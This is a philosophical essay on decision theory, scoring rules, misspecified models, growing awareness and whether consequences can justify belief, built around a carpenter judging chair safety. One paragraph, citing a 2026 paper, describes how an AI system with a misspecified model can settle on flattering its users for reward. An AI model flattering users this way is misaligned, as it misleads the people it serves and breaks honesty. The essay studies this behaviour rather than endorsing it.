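Other measures of accuracy correspond to other assumptions. Statisticians call a measure proper if agents always expect to do best by reporting their own probability. Schervish showed that each proper measure amounts to an average loss over yes-or-no decisions, with its own weights for different thresholds. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes the weight at each threshold as the density of decisions the agent might face there. The logarithmic score, which is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, weights a threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)),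 so a threshold of 0.01 gets about 25 times as much weight as one of 0.5.

These weights can change which forecast is more accurate. Suppose the true chance of a break is 0.02, and one carpenter writes 0.001 while another writes 0.05. The forecast of 0.001 is better by the Brier score, where its expected penalty is 0.0004 more than that of a forecast of 0.02, compared with 0.0009 more for 0.05. The forecast of 0.05 is better by the logarithmic score, where its expected penalty is 0.012 more, compared with 0.041 more for 0.001. A forecast of 0.02 would have been best by both scores.

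Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is above a threshold, which different authorities put at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models for predicting that risk. One of them, which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But when they averaged the loss only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, this model's loss was about 18% lower than the others'. It is therefore the better model for deciding about tamoxifen, but not for deciding about a treatment with a much higher threshold.

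They also reviewed 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. At two of them, more than half the papers measured performance by the share of yes-or-no predictions that were right. This amounts to giving everybody a threshold of 1/2. If a chair breaks 5% of the time, always answering "it will hold" is right 95% of the time but would be terrible advice for the person with the bad hip.

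In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Ben Levinstein (2017) uses Schervish's theorem to explain why accuracy is worth having. He assumes that all value is ultimately practical and imagines an agent that doesn't yet know which decisions it will face. That agent will value its beliefs by a proper measure of accuracy, and the right measure depends on the decisions it expects. Levinstein calls the value of accuracy "quasi-separable" from practical value because we can assess a belief without naming a particular decision. A defender of purely epistemic value can accept the mathematics but deny that usefulness is what makes accuracy good.

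Defenders of separation can keep much of their position. The true probability is the best one to use for every decision threshold, so no decision-maker has a reason to want the model builder to aim at anything else. Some comparisons between wrong estimates don't depend on the decision-maker's aims either. If the true chance is 0.08, an estimate of 0.10 is at least as good as 0.20 for everybody. The accuracy argument for Bayes' rule also still holds, because it works with any proper measure of accuracy.

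But the defender has to concede that imperfect models can't all be ranked without considering what people want from them. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* goes further, arguing that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a declared set of plans and values. That seems too strong for a perfect model, which is the best available for any plan and any values, but right for most comparisons between the models engineers have. The Brier derivation doesn't remove this dependence for planners, because it covers only yes-or-no decisions about single events. A planner compares thousands of action sequences, and errors can build up at every step.

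A carpenter with time to inspect only the legs or the seat therefore has a reason to ask who will be using the chair.

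## Errors that lie outside every hypothesis considered

A carpenter who knows exactly who will use the chair, and inspects it with that person in mind, may still never think to check the glue. The commenter in the forum exchange raised this worry because an agent has to look for its mistakes using the model it already has. Whether an agent can catch an error it cannot conceive of depends on the kind of error and on what counts as catching it.

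### False beliefs, misspecification and unawareness

Suppose a chair's glue is failing, so that the chair breaks one time in five when someone sits on it. A carpenter has considered that the glue might be failing, but gives this a probability of only 0.01. That probability is too low, but Bayes' rule can correct it as evidence comes in.

Another carpenter allows only the two original hypotheses, that the chair is cracked and breaks half the time or that it is sound and never breaks. Neither is true, so this model is misspecified. The carpenter may know about glue and have left it out to simplify the arithmetic.

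A third carpenter has never thought of glue. This unawareness need not lead to misspecification. If the carpenter ignores causes and considers every chance of breaking from 0 to 1, the true figure of 0.2 is among them, and the carpenter will learn it after enough sittings.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 30% or 80% of the time, and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Before each toss, the agent can buy a bet for 0.4 that pays 1 on heads. The bet's expected value is 0.5, so buying it gains 0.1 on average.

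Relative entropy measures how badly a hypothesis fits what a process really produces. For a fair coin and a hypothesis on which heads has probability *q*, it is

K(q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5 / q) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / (1 − q))

This is 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.223 for the 80% one. The difference, 0.136, is how much each toss raises the log odds in favour of 30% on average. Multiplying the probabilities directly gives the same result. A head and a tail together have a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the 30% hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the 80% one, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favour of 30% by about 1.31.

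| Tosses, half of them heads | Odds for 30% over 80% | Agent's probability of heads | Buys at 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.402 | Yes |
| 20 | 15 | 0.33 | No |
| 100 | about 800,000 | 0.30 | No |

Real tosses don't split so evenly, but the average drift grows with the number of tosses, while the random fluctuations grow only with its square root. The agent therefore eventually stops buying for good, and more data makes it more confident.

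The agent first made the right choice, but learning led it to the wrong one. Watching the coin looked worthwhile because the agent expected that finding out which hypothesis was true would raise the value of the offer from 0.15 a toss to 0.20. In fact, watching lowered the value from 0.10 to zero. Good's theorem shows only that free evidence looks worthwhile under the agent's current probabilities, which assigned no chance to the coin being fair. An agent convinced of the 80% hypothesis would have kept buying, so here the hypothesis that fits the data worse leads to the better choice.

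Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, an agent with a wrong model eventually concentrates its probability on a particular set of its hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that even in very flexible models these are the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy. If the set contains more than one hypothesis, the agent may never settle. If the coin agent had considered 30% and 70%, which fit a fair coin equally badly, a lead of ten heads would make it favour 70% by about 4,800 to 1, and a later lead of ten tails would make it just as sure of 30%. Both leads would keep recurring, so the agent would keep switching between the two hypotheses.

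Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain why such an agent doesn't suspect that the truth lies outside its hypotheses. The agent can learn the truth only if it starts by giving the truth some probability, and it is certain that it has. It also believes that the theorems guaranteeing convergence on the truth apply, because it gives zero probability to the data on which they would fail.

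### When actions decide what the agent observes

The agent's bets don't affect how the coin lands, but Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents whose actions affect what they see. In the equilibrium they define, the agent acts in the best way given its beliefs, and it gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data its actions produce. The fit is weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so actions it never takes don't count. They proved that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

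One of their examples is a monopolist with no costs who can charge 2 or 10. At a price of 2, average sales are 34 and revenue is 68. At 10, average sales are 2 and revenue is 20. The monopolist assumes that average sales are *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values are 42 for *a* and 4 for *b*, each just outside its assumed range.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line has *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. This line predicts sales at 2 exactly, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price to 10. Sales at that price average only 2, and every line that fits this average predicts more revenue at a price of 2. The only equilibrium is to charge 10 one time in 36. With that mixture, the best-fitting line predicts revenue of about 66.7 at either price, though charging 2 actually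 brings in more than three times as much as charging 10.

The monopolist already tries both prices indefinitely and sees the sales each time, so adding random noise to its choices can't correct its error, as it would have for the controller whose model gave it no reason to push.

Esponda and Pouzo also describe an instructor whose students perform at random, so that a worse performance usually follows a good one and a better one usually follows a bad one. The instructor has never considered this and attributes the changes to praise and criticism. An instructor who praises above-average performances and criticises the rest will conclude that criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by the same amount. This gives the instructor a reason to criticise some good performances too. Suppose an undeserved comment lowers the instructor's payoff by twice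 the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium the instructor criticises 81% of performances and praises only the best. Praise then seems to lower the next performance by 1.4 standard deviations, so the instructor's own policy has made the evidence against praise look stronger.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies how beliefs like these change over time. In what it calls the self-defeating regime, the agent's probabilities never converge, even with infinite data.

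*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies Esponda and Pouzo's equilibrium to AI systems that flatter their users. If a system has a correct model, it settles on flattery or honesty, whichever earns more reward. With a misspecified model, it can settle on either if both earn a reward more than half the time. For example, suppose a system considers only two hypotheses, that flattery earns a reward 80% of the time and honesty 20%, or the reverse. The actual rates are 60% for flattery and 90% for honesty. A system that flatters is rewarded 60% of the time, which is closer to 80% than to 20%, so it favors the first hypothesis and keeps flattering.

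### Small worlds

These agents know which quantities matter but are wrong about which values are possible. An agent may also leave out a whole consideration. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagines a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage uses four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. The cook can add states in this way for any doubt they can put into words, but not for one that has never occurred to them.

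Someone who took the method to its logical extreme would list every possible state of the world and choose a single plan for the rest of their life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because even planning a picnic or playing chess this way is far beyond human powers. People instead confine their attention to what he called a small world, a problem simple enough to survey completely. Savage could not formulate criteria for selecting small worlds and suspected that selecting them was a matter of judgement and experience.

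Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why the restriction matters for updating. On Binmore's reading, Savage's agent imagines each piece of evidence that might arrive, asks what it would then believe, and adjusts its answers until they are consistent. It doesn't start from a prior, and Bayes' rule only saves it from having to remember all its answers. When something happens that the agent never imagined, it has no answer prepared, and it may reasonably change its mind in a way that violates the rule.

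### New possibilities and old ratios

Suppose the carpenter who gave a probability of 0.1 to a crack and 0.9 to a sound chair now hears that glue can fail. The carpenter can't use Bayes' rule to give this third hypothesis any probability, because the probabilities of the first two already add up to 1.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the agent make room for a new hypothesis by scaling down its old probabilities while keeping their ratios. If the carpenter gives failing glue a probability of 0.2, the crack gets 0.08 and the sound chair 0.72, which keeps their ratio at 1 to 9. Suppose a cracked chair breaks half the time and one with failing glue breaks 30% of the time. The chance of a break rises from 0.05 to 0.10, just above the ordinary sitter's threshold, so the sitter should now stand. However, this decision depends on the 0.2, which the rule doesn't determine.

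Keeping the ratios is reasonable if the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it often does. In one of their examples, your partner tells you they have to work late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you.

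In a made-up example, you gave an affair a probability of 0.1 and an innocent friendship 0.9 before the visit. You thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.3 given an affair, but only 0.001 given friendship, because you could think of no innocent reason for it. After the visit, you therefore considered an affair about 33 times as likely as friendship. Once you think of the party, you might raise the 0.001 to 0.05, which makes friendship more likely by 3 to 2.

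A defender could keep the ratio from before the visit, 1 to 9, and redo the update, but the rule would then need a way to tell which of your earlier probabilities to preserve. This reply is harder to make in another of Steele and Stefánsson's cases. You are wondering whether the foreign-language film at the cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and you realize that the language could be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy, although you have added no genres to the list and seen nothing new.

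One might instead split the episode into two steps, so that the agent's probability ratios stay fixed when it thinks of the new possibility and change when it separately learns something. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. They conclude that no general rule determines which probabilities an agent should hold fixed when its awareness grows. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Anna Mahtani likewise argues that no plausible restriction of the ratio rule gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes these cases to show that we need an account of how the agent revises its list of possibilities before we need a rule for extending its probabilities to the new list.

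Binmore suggests keeping the probabilities of old events and giving each new event the widest range of probabilities that these permit. The carpenter gave "the chair breaks" a probability of 0.05. "The chair breaks because the glue fails" is part of that event, so its probability lies between 0 and 0.05. This avoids inventing a figure such as 0.2, but it means that the carpenter can't raise the chance of a break above 0.05 after hearing about glue, which seems wrong.

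The carpenter may choose to ask a colleague what else could go wrong, but taking in the answer isn't a choice among acts. It changes the set of hypotheses that Bayes' rule works on, so it isn't an update by that rule either.

### Checking a model without naming a rival

The coin agent could have discovered that something was wrong without thinking of a fair coin. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it is nearly certain of the 30% hypothesis. Yet if that hypothesis were true, 50 or more heads would come up in only about 2 of every 100,000 series of 100 tosses. This calculation doesn't involve a fair coin or any other rival hypothesis. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem because it only compares the hypotheses with one another, and the 80% hypothesis fits the tosses even worse.

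An agent can therefore notice that its model has failed even when it can't conceive of the error, but noticing the failure isn't enough to identify the error. Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating data from a fitted model and comparing it with the real data, preferably on a graph, because the pattern of the misfit often suggests what to change. In their work on American elections, they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state, but graphs of the survey data didn't match this assumption. When they let the effect vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

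In another study, Gelman and a colleague examined the redrawing of electoral districts. The usual model assumes that redrawing shifts the outcome by the same amount everywhere, in favour of one party or the other. In a graph of the data, however, the lines for states with and without new districts had different slopes, and the main effect of redrawing was to reduce partisan bias. Nobody had proposed a reduction in bias as an alternative when the graph ruled out the first model.

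A check finds only the kind of error it is sensitive to. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, but the agent believes it is an ordinary fair coin. Counting heads will never expose the mistake, but counting how often the result changes will, since 100 tosses contain 99 changes instead of about 50. No check of past data will expose a fault that appears only in situations the agent has not yet met.

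Comparing simulated data with real data is neither choosing nor updating, because it doesn't rank acts or shift probability between hypotheses. The agent's own model gives it no reason to run this test, since the agent is already certain of the answer. Gelman and Shalizi assign the job to a statistician, who uses the Bayesian agent as a tool and doesn't share its certainty. An engineer could also program a machine to run such checks. Deciding which checks to run does involve choice, and Gelman and Shalizi advise looking for the errors that would undermine the conclusions one cares about.

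### A probability for "something else"

The agent might avoid all this by setting aside some probability for hypotheses it hasn't thought of. For example, the coin agent could give a probability of 0.01 to a third hypothesis, under which every long-run frequency of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and split the rest equally between the other two. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the third hypothesis's probability would rise to about 0.94, and the agent would buy the bet.

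This is ordinary updating, and it works because "something else" came with definite predictions. The agent needs those predictions to have a P(e | h) to put into Bayes' rule, but they make "something else" just another hypothesis that may be wrong, and this one would still miss the alternating coin. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding "none of the above" can substantially change the other probabilities, so it is more than a small technical fix. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of everything it has left out when it can't describe what that includes.

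An agent can still have evidence about how often it is surprised. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that learn about causes and abandon their beliefs whenever an observation contradicts them. After each surprise, the basic agent is again certain that one of its current models is true, however often it has been surprised before. The paper therefore adds an agent that is aware of being unaware. Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to set the probability of "something else" from the agent's past experience of its own limited awareness. A carpenter who has been surprised by five chairs in a hundred might start with a probability of 0.05.

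To act on that figure, the agent also needs a value for outcomes it can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) show how to derive both the probability and the value from an agent's choices. Suppose the sitter reserves a probability of 0.05 for an unknown mishap while sitting and values it at −100. Sitting, which was worth 4.5, is now worth 0.95 × 4.5 − 5, or about −0.7, so the sitter stands. But if an unknown mishap is just as likely while standing, the value of standing falls from 0 to −5, and sitting is better again. Reserving probability for the unknown changes the decision only if the agent thinks some options are more exposed to it than others, which requires some knowledge of the unknown.

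### Decision rules that hedge

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, leave the hypotheses alone and change the rule for choosing. Their agent has a set Q of models it takes seriously, but fears that none of them is correct. It therefore also considers every other probability distribution *p*, and values an act by

V(act) = minₚ { expected utility of the act under *p* + λ · R(p, Q) }

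R(p, Q) is the relative entropy between *p* and the nearest model in Q. It acts as a penalty, so distributions far from every model in Q have little influence. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and a lower λ represents more fear of misspecification. If λ is infinite, the agent considers only the models in Q and judges the act by the worst of them.

Suppose the coin agent has only the 30% hypothesis left in Q after the tosses. Besides the bet on heads, it can take a bet that costs 0.6 and returns 1 on tails.

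| Bet | True value | Value if heads has probability 0.3 | Value with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, for 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Tails, for 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

An ordinary agent buys the bet on tails and loses 0.1 a toss, while the hedging agent turns it down. With λ at 2, the hedging agent would value the bet at 0.04 and buy it. The protection therefore works only if the agent is afraid enough, and the formula doesn't determine how afraid it should be. The published version, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), extends the approach to a broader criterion that includes a Bayesian form.

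This remedy is part of choosing. The distribution that produces the minimum changes with the bet on offer, so it isn't a belief. The agent guards against a coin that lands heads 54% of the time when considering the bet on tails, and against one that lands heads only 14% of the time when considering the bet on heads. As with Hansen and Sargent's pessimistic forecasts, the agent must know the payoffs to work out either figure.

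As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out, only the outside analyst in Esponda and Pouzo's work suspects that the agents' models are wrong, and the agents maximise expected utility as usual. In the 2026 paper, the agents themselves have this suspicion. Esponda and Pouzo also require only that beliefs be the best available fit to what the agents observe, however poor, but the 2026 paper requires beliefs to match what the agents observe when they act, so an agent that saw heads half the time could not go on believing that the chance of heads was 30%.

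Hedging alone would not improve the agent's belief. The hedging agent rejects both the bad bet on tails and the good bet on heads, and it values the good bet even less than the ordinary agent does.

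## Whether good consequences can be a reason to believe

An agent that hedges uses payoffs to choose which possibilities to guard against, but not what to believe. But holding a belief can itself have consequences. A patient who expects to recover may be more likely to do so, and a furniture dealer who believes that all the chairs are sound may sell more of them. An agent that chooses by consequences might therefore choose its beliefs that way too.

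### Pascal's wager

In the *Pensées* (1670), Blaise Pascal argued that it pays to believe in God. Suppose that God exists with probability *p* and gives believers a reward worth G, while believing costs *c* in lost pleasures. Believing is then better than not believing by

p · G − c

If G is infinite, this sum is infinite for any *p* above zero. A common objection is that some other god might give an infinite reward to people who refuse to believe for gain, which would make the sum for refusing infinite too.

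Pascal's wager gives no reason to raise *p*, the probability that God exists. Someone who puts it at 0.001 and accepts the argument has the same evidence as before, but now wants a belief they don't have. Pascal advised such people to take holy water and have masses said, as believers do, until belief came. Someone who thinks good consequences are never a reason to believe can therefore still accept the wager as a reason to go to mass.

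### Whether only evidence counts

In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), Thomas Kelly argued that evidence gives people reasons to believe things whether or not they have any use for the truth. Most people don't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but good evidence that he was would still give them a reason to believe it. Someone who plans to see a film may prefer not to know how it ends, but if a friend blurts out the ending, that person has a strong reason to believe it. If evidence gave people reasons only by serving their goals, the people in these examples would have no reason to believe what they were told.

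These cases suggest that evidence can give someone a reason to believe something without depending on a goal. The conclusion that only evidence can give a reason to believe requires a further premise, and a popular one is that nobody can believe something for a reward. Someone offered $1,000 to believe that a wooden chair is made of glass may want to believe it but won't.

Avni (2021) observes in *Problems with purely pragmatic belief* that people typically answer "What should I believe?" by pointing to the evidence and "What should I do?" by pointing to what is right. Rinard (2017) rejects this contrast in *No Exception for Belief*. Under Rinard's view, Equal Treatment, holding a belief is rational on the same grounds as wearing a raincoat or mowing the lawn. Rinard imagines a machine with three buttons. One takes you to a rainforest, one plays a favourite CD, and one makes you believe in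 an afterlife despite your strong evidence against one. If all three would make you happier, and that is a good enough reason to press the first two, Rinard sees no reason to make an exception for the third.

The machine also counters the premise about rewards, since it would make believing as easy as pressing a button. In *Equal treatment for belief* (2019), Rinard adds that people already have some control over their beliefs, for instance by choosing which evidence to attend to, and will probably gain more as technology improves.

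Evidence can still matter under Equal Treatment. Rinard compares it to the colour of a chair, which has no automatic bearing on whether to sit in it but would matter if sitting in a blue chair served your ends. True beliefs usually do serve people's ends, so it is usually rational to follow the evidence, just as it is usually rational for a singer to stay in tune. But a singer should go off key if a tyrant threatens to torture anyone who doesn't, and it can likewise be rational to believe against the evidence when that better serves your ends.

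One of Rinard's examples is a patient whose chances improve if she believes she will recover. Suppose her chance of recovery is 0.5 + 0.1*x*, where *x* is her confidence that she will recover. Her confidence is accurate only if *x* equals 0.5 + 0.1*x*, which makes it about 0.56. If she were certain, her chance would be 0.6. Her optimism up to 0.56 therefore makes itself true, and an evidentialist can approve of it. Going from 0.56 to 1 raises her chance of recovery by about 4 percentage points, but it may have bad effects too, such as leading her not to make a will.

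One compromise is that the patient's certainty would be rational in one sense, because it helps her, and irrational in another, because it goes beyond her evidence. Rinard objects that nobody could then aim to be fully rational, since a person can't both hold a belief and not hold it. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because kindness and profit are both genuine standards even though a person may be unable to do what is both kindest and most profitable.

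A harder problem for Equal Treatment is how to work out which beliefs are beneficial. Suppose a mind-reader offers the person with the bad hip a prize worth 30 for becoming certain that a chair is sound, when its chance of breaking is 0.05. Once certain, the person will sit. Given the 0.05 chance, sitting is worth −40.5 to them, so accepting the offer is worth −10.5. Judged by the beliefs they would have afterwards, sitting is worth 10 and the offer 40. To see that the offer is bad, the person has to use 0.05, and the reason to use that figure is the evidence about the chair, not the benefit of believing it.

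Christensen (2021) argues in *The Ineliminability of Epistemic Rationality* that a purely practical notion of rationality is not enough, even for explaining rational action. The mind-reader's offer supports this. If Equal Treatment is correct, the rules for belief are just the rules for choice, so separation of justification fails as an account of what people should believe. But a pragmatist still needs a world model that follows the evidence, if only to find out when it would be worth believing something the evidence doesn't support.

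### One false belief for many true ones

Many philosophers hold that truth and error are the only consequences that bear on belief. Epistemic consequentialism, in its usual form, is the view that people should believe whatever best promotes having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. It excludes benefits such as money and comfort, but it permits accepting one false belief in order to gain several true ones.

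Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, discusses an example that goes back to Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. The scientist lies too badly to fool the review board, so the only way to get the grant is to believe in God. The research would then produce many important true beliefs, but almost nobody thinks that the grant would justify the belief in God. Berker concludes that whether a belief in one proposition promotes truth about others is irrelevant to whether it is justified. Berker calls this the separateness of propositions, after the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons.

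A consequentialist could count only the beliefs that a person holds now, which excludes the scientist's later discoveries. Berker replies that this restriction looks designed to escape the objection, and that it fits badly with deliberation, which takes time and aims at a true belief at the end. The restriction also fails to prevent trades among beliefs held at the same time. Suppose you know that exactly one of three propositions is false, have no idea which, and believe all three. If a true belief counts as 1 and a false one as −1, you score 1, while suspending judgment on all three scores 0.

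Using probabilities removes the second problem. Giving each of the three propositions a probability of 2/3 produces a total squared error of about 0.67, while being certain of all three produces an error of 1. But probabilities don't prevent bribes like the scientist's grant. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves described Emily, who can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she gives a probability of 0 to there being a child on the grass, all ten will come out to play. If she gives it a probability of 1, each will have a one-half chance of coming out. Joyce and Weatherson note that this is the only one of Greaves's cases that is a problem for every form of consequentialism she discusses.

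Emily does best to be certain that the other children will come out in the first case, and to give each a 0.5 probability of coming out in the second. The table shows her total squared error. Its last row covers ten further propositions, each stating that the child on the grass is there and that a particular child comes out.

| Propositions | Emily denies what she sees | Emily believes what she sees |
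|---|---|---|
| The child on the grass | 1 | 0 |
| The ten other children | 0 | 2.5 |
| The ten combined propositions | 10 | 2.5 |

On the first two rows alone, Emily's error is 1 if she denies that there is a child on the grass and 2.5 if she believes it. Joyce and Weatherson reply that this count leaves out the other falsehoods she commits herself to by denying it. She must also deny all ten combined propositions, which are all true. With the last row included, her error is 11 if she denies what she sees and 5 if she believes it. Believing what she sees also gives the lower error if one counts every proposition that can be built from the original eleven.

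This reply depends on which propositions count. If Emily considers only propositions about individual children, the bribe still works, and it isn't clear why a theory of rational belief should depend on how many propositions she considers. A more direct answer is that a belief should fit the facts, which is different from making other facts easier to fit. If we hold fixed what the other ten children do, denying that there is a child in front of her makes Emily less accurate.

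That answer preserves the accuracy argument for Bayes' rule, which already assumed that the agent's probabilities don't affect what they are about. The argument can still show that 0.31 is the right probability of a crack after a creak. But it can no longer rest only on the claim that accuracy is good and agents should bring about as much of it as possible, because that claim would also require Emily to deny what she sees.

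### Counting the consequences of thinking

A participant in an online forum contrasted two theories of how to think. One is to build models that predict accurately and then use them to decide which actions will have the best consequences. The other is to do whatever has the best consequences, including the consequences of the thinking itself. The participant preferred the first because it is simpler, but conceded that it can't be the complete theory, because a thinker's model of the world is also part of the world and has effects of its own.

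The two theories give the same answer about the carpenter's slip of paper as long as the number on it matters only through what people do with it. They give different answers about Emily, the patient, and an agent short of time, for whom even an accurate calculation may not be worth the time.

The participant worried mainly about people who use the second theory as an excuse for bias, and the case against them rested partly on what happens when many people share a model. Suppose ten neighbours keep a common list of how likely their chairs are to break. Each can understate the risk of their own chairs, which gains them 1 in sales and costs each of the other nine 0.5. If all ten do it, each ends up 3.5 worse off. Each would want a different distortion, so the rule they are most likely to agree on is to make the list accurate.

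Another participant in the discussion pointed out that interests sometimes converge. If everyone would benefit from the same inaccuracy, the argument gives them no reason to reject it. The argument therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of accuracy, especially for shared models, but that presumption depends on the consequences of being accurate.

### How much evidence is enough

Someone who would never believe a thing because it pays may still ask for more evidence when a mistake would be serious. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to do this as part of their work. The argument has four premises:

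1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.

It follows that scientists make value judgments in their role as scientists. Rudner gives the example of a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We would demand much stronger evidence to accept that the drug is safe than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

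Rudner argued that the stakes determine how strong the evidence must be. He did not say that a drug company's hopes are evidence for its drug. Accepting "the chair will hold" and sitting down requires a probability above about 0.91 for the ordinary sitter and 0.99 for the person with the bad hip. A carpenter who may write only "safe" or "unsafe" therefore has to know who will read it.

### Jeffrey's reply and Levi's alternative

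In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory values acts by the news they bring, rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are and leave it to others to act, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. A single hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so a level of evidence high enough for all of them would be too high for some.

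This is the argument for writing 0.05 on the slip instead of "safe", so that each sitter can apply their own threshold. Jeffrey's reply therefore establishes computational separation for this decision, provided the carpenter has a definite probability and can pass it on.

Rudner anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.05 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.05, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. This seems wrong about the carpenter's state of mind, since a person can be 95% confident that a chair will hold without first accepting a hypothesis about how confident to be. But reporting a number to other people is an act, and they may rely on it.

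Katie Steele develops this point in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She agrees that critics were right to reject Rudner's argument as it stood, but defends its conclusion by considering the format in which scientists have to report their results and how private decisions differ from public ones. Suppose the carpenter's form has one box for a risk below 1% and another for 1% or more, and the carpenter's evidence fits anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. Ticking the lower box may lead the person with the bad hip to sit on a chair they should avoid, while ticking the higher one may keep them off a chair that is good enough. The carpenter has to risk one of these mistakes, and the evidence doesn't determine which is worse.

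A bigger form would help, and an ideal one would have room for the carpenter's whole state of opinion. Jeffrey's reply therefore still holds as advice to report as much as the reader can use, but it doesn't show that a short report can be neutral.

Isaac Levi accepted the first premise and rejected the last. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), he distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for a practical purpose. On his view, scientists do accept hypotheses, but their commitment to the standards of scientific inference determines how cautious they should be, so they needn't weigh the practical harm of each possible mistake.

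In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi gave a rule that works this way. The inquirer lists *n* hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and rejects any whose probability is below *q*/*n*. The inquirer chooses *q* between 0 and 1, with a higher *q* reflecting more willingness to risk error in return for information. With two hypotheses and a *q* of 0.3, the carpenter rejects "cracked" if its probability is below 0.15. If the probability is 0.1, the carpenter accepts that the chair is sound. If a creak then raises it to 0.31, the carpenter suspends judgment.

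This rule doesn't take the risk of injury into account, though *q* is still a value of a kind, since it sets how much information is worth. But sitters can't always rely on the result. Someone with a bad hip would be foolish to treat a chair as sound when it has a 0.1 chance of being cracked. Levi can reply that accepting a hypothesis in science doesn't oblige anyone to stake their safety on it. But then people still need the probability to decide whether to sit, so Levi's carpenter has to supply Jeffrey's slip as well.

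### Values in the choice of method

Jeffrey's carpenter has to get the number from somewhere. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that scientists risk harmful errors before they draw a conclusion, when they choose a method, describe the evidence and interpret it. In her main example, research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical, while not counting them makes people more likely to go on being exposed to a dangerous one.

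The carpenter may also face a borderline case. Suppose pressing on the seat makes a faint noise that might or might not count as a creak. The usual prior probability of a crack is 0.1.

| How the carpenter records the noise | Probability of a crack | Chance of a break | Ordinary sitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a creak | 0.31 | 0.154 | Stands |
| As silence | 0.03 | 0.014 | Sits |
| As a noise 1.5 times as likely from a cracked chair | 0.14 | 0.071 | Sits |

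A carpenter who says "when in doubt, call it a creak" will prevent some falls but also keep people off some good chairs. The third row shows how a carpenter who follows Jeffrey would update on the noise itself, in proportion to how much it favours a crack, without having to classify it.

This works for one noise. But in a long study, a scientist has to decide which features of each slide or sound to record, how to calibrate the instruments, and which statistical model relates one to the other. In principle, the scientist could assign probabilities to the alternatives at every point and carry them all through to the end, but in practice nobody can do this for more than a few decisions, for the same reason that no carpenter can consider every combination of 300 features. The scientist has to settle the rest some other way, and each way makes some errors more likely than others.

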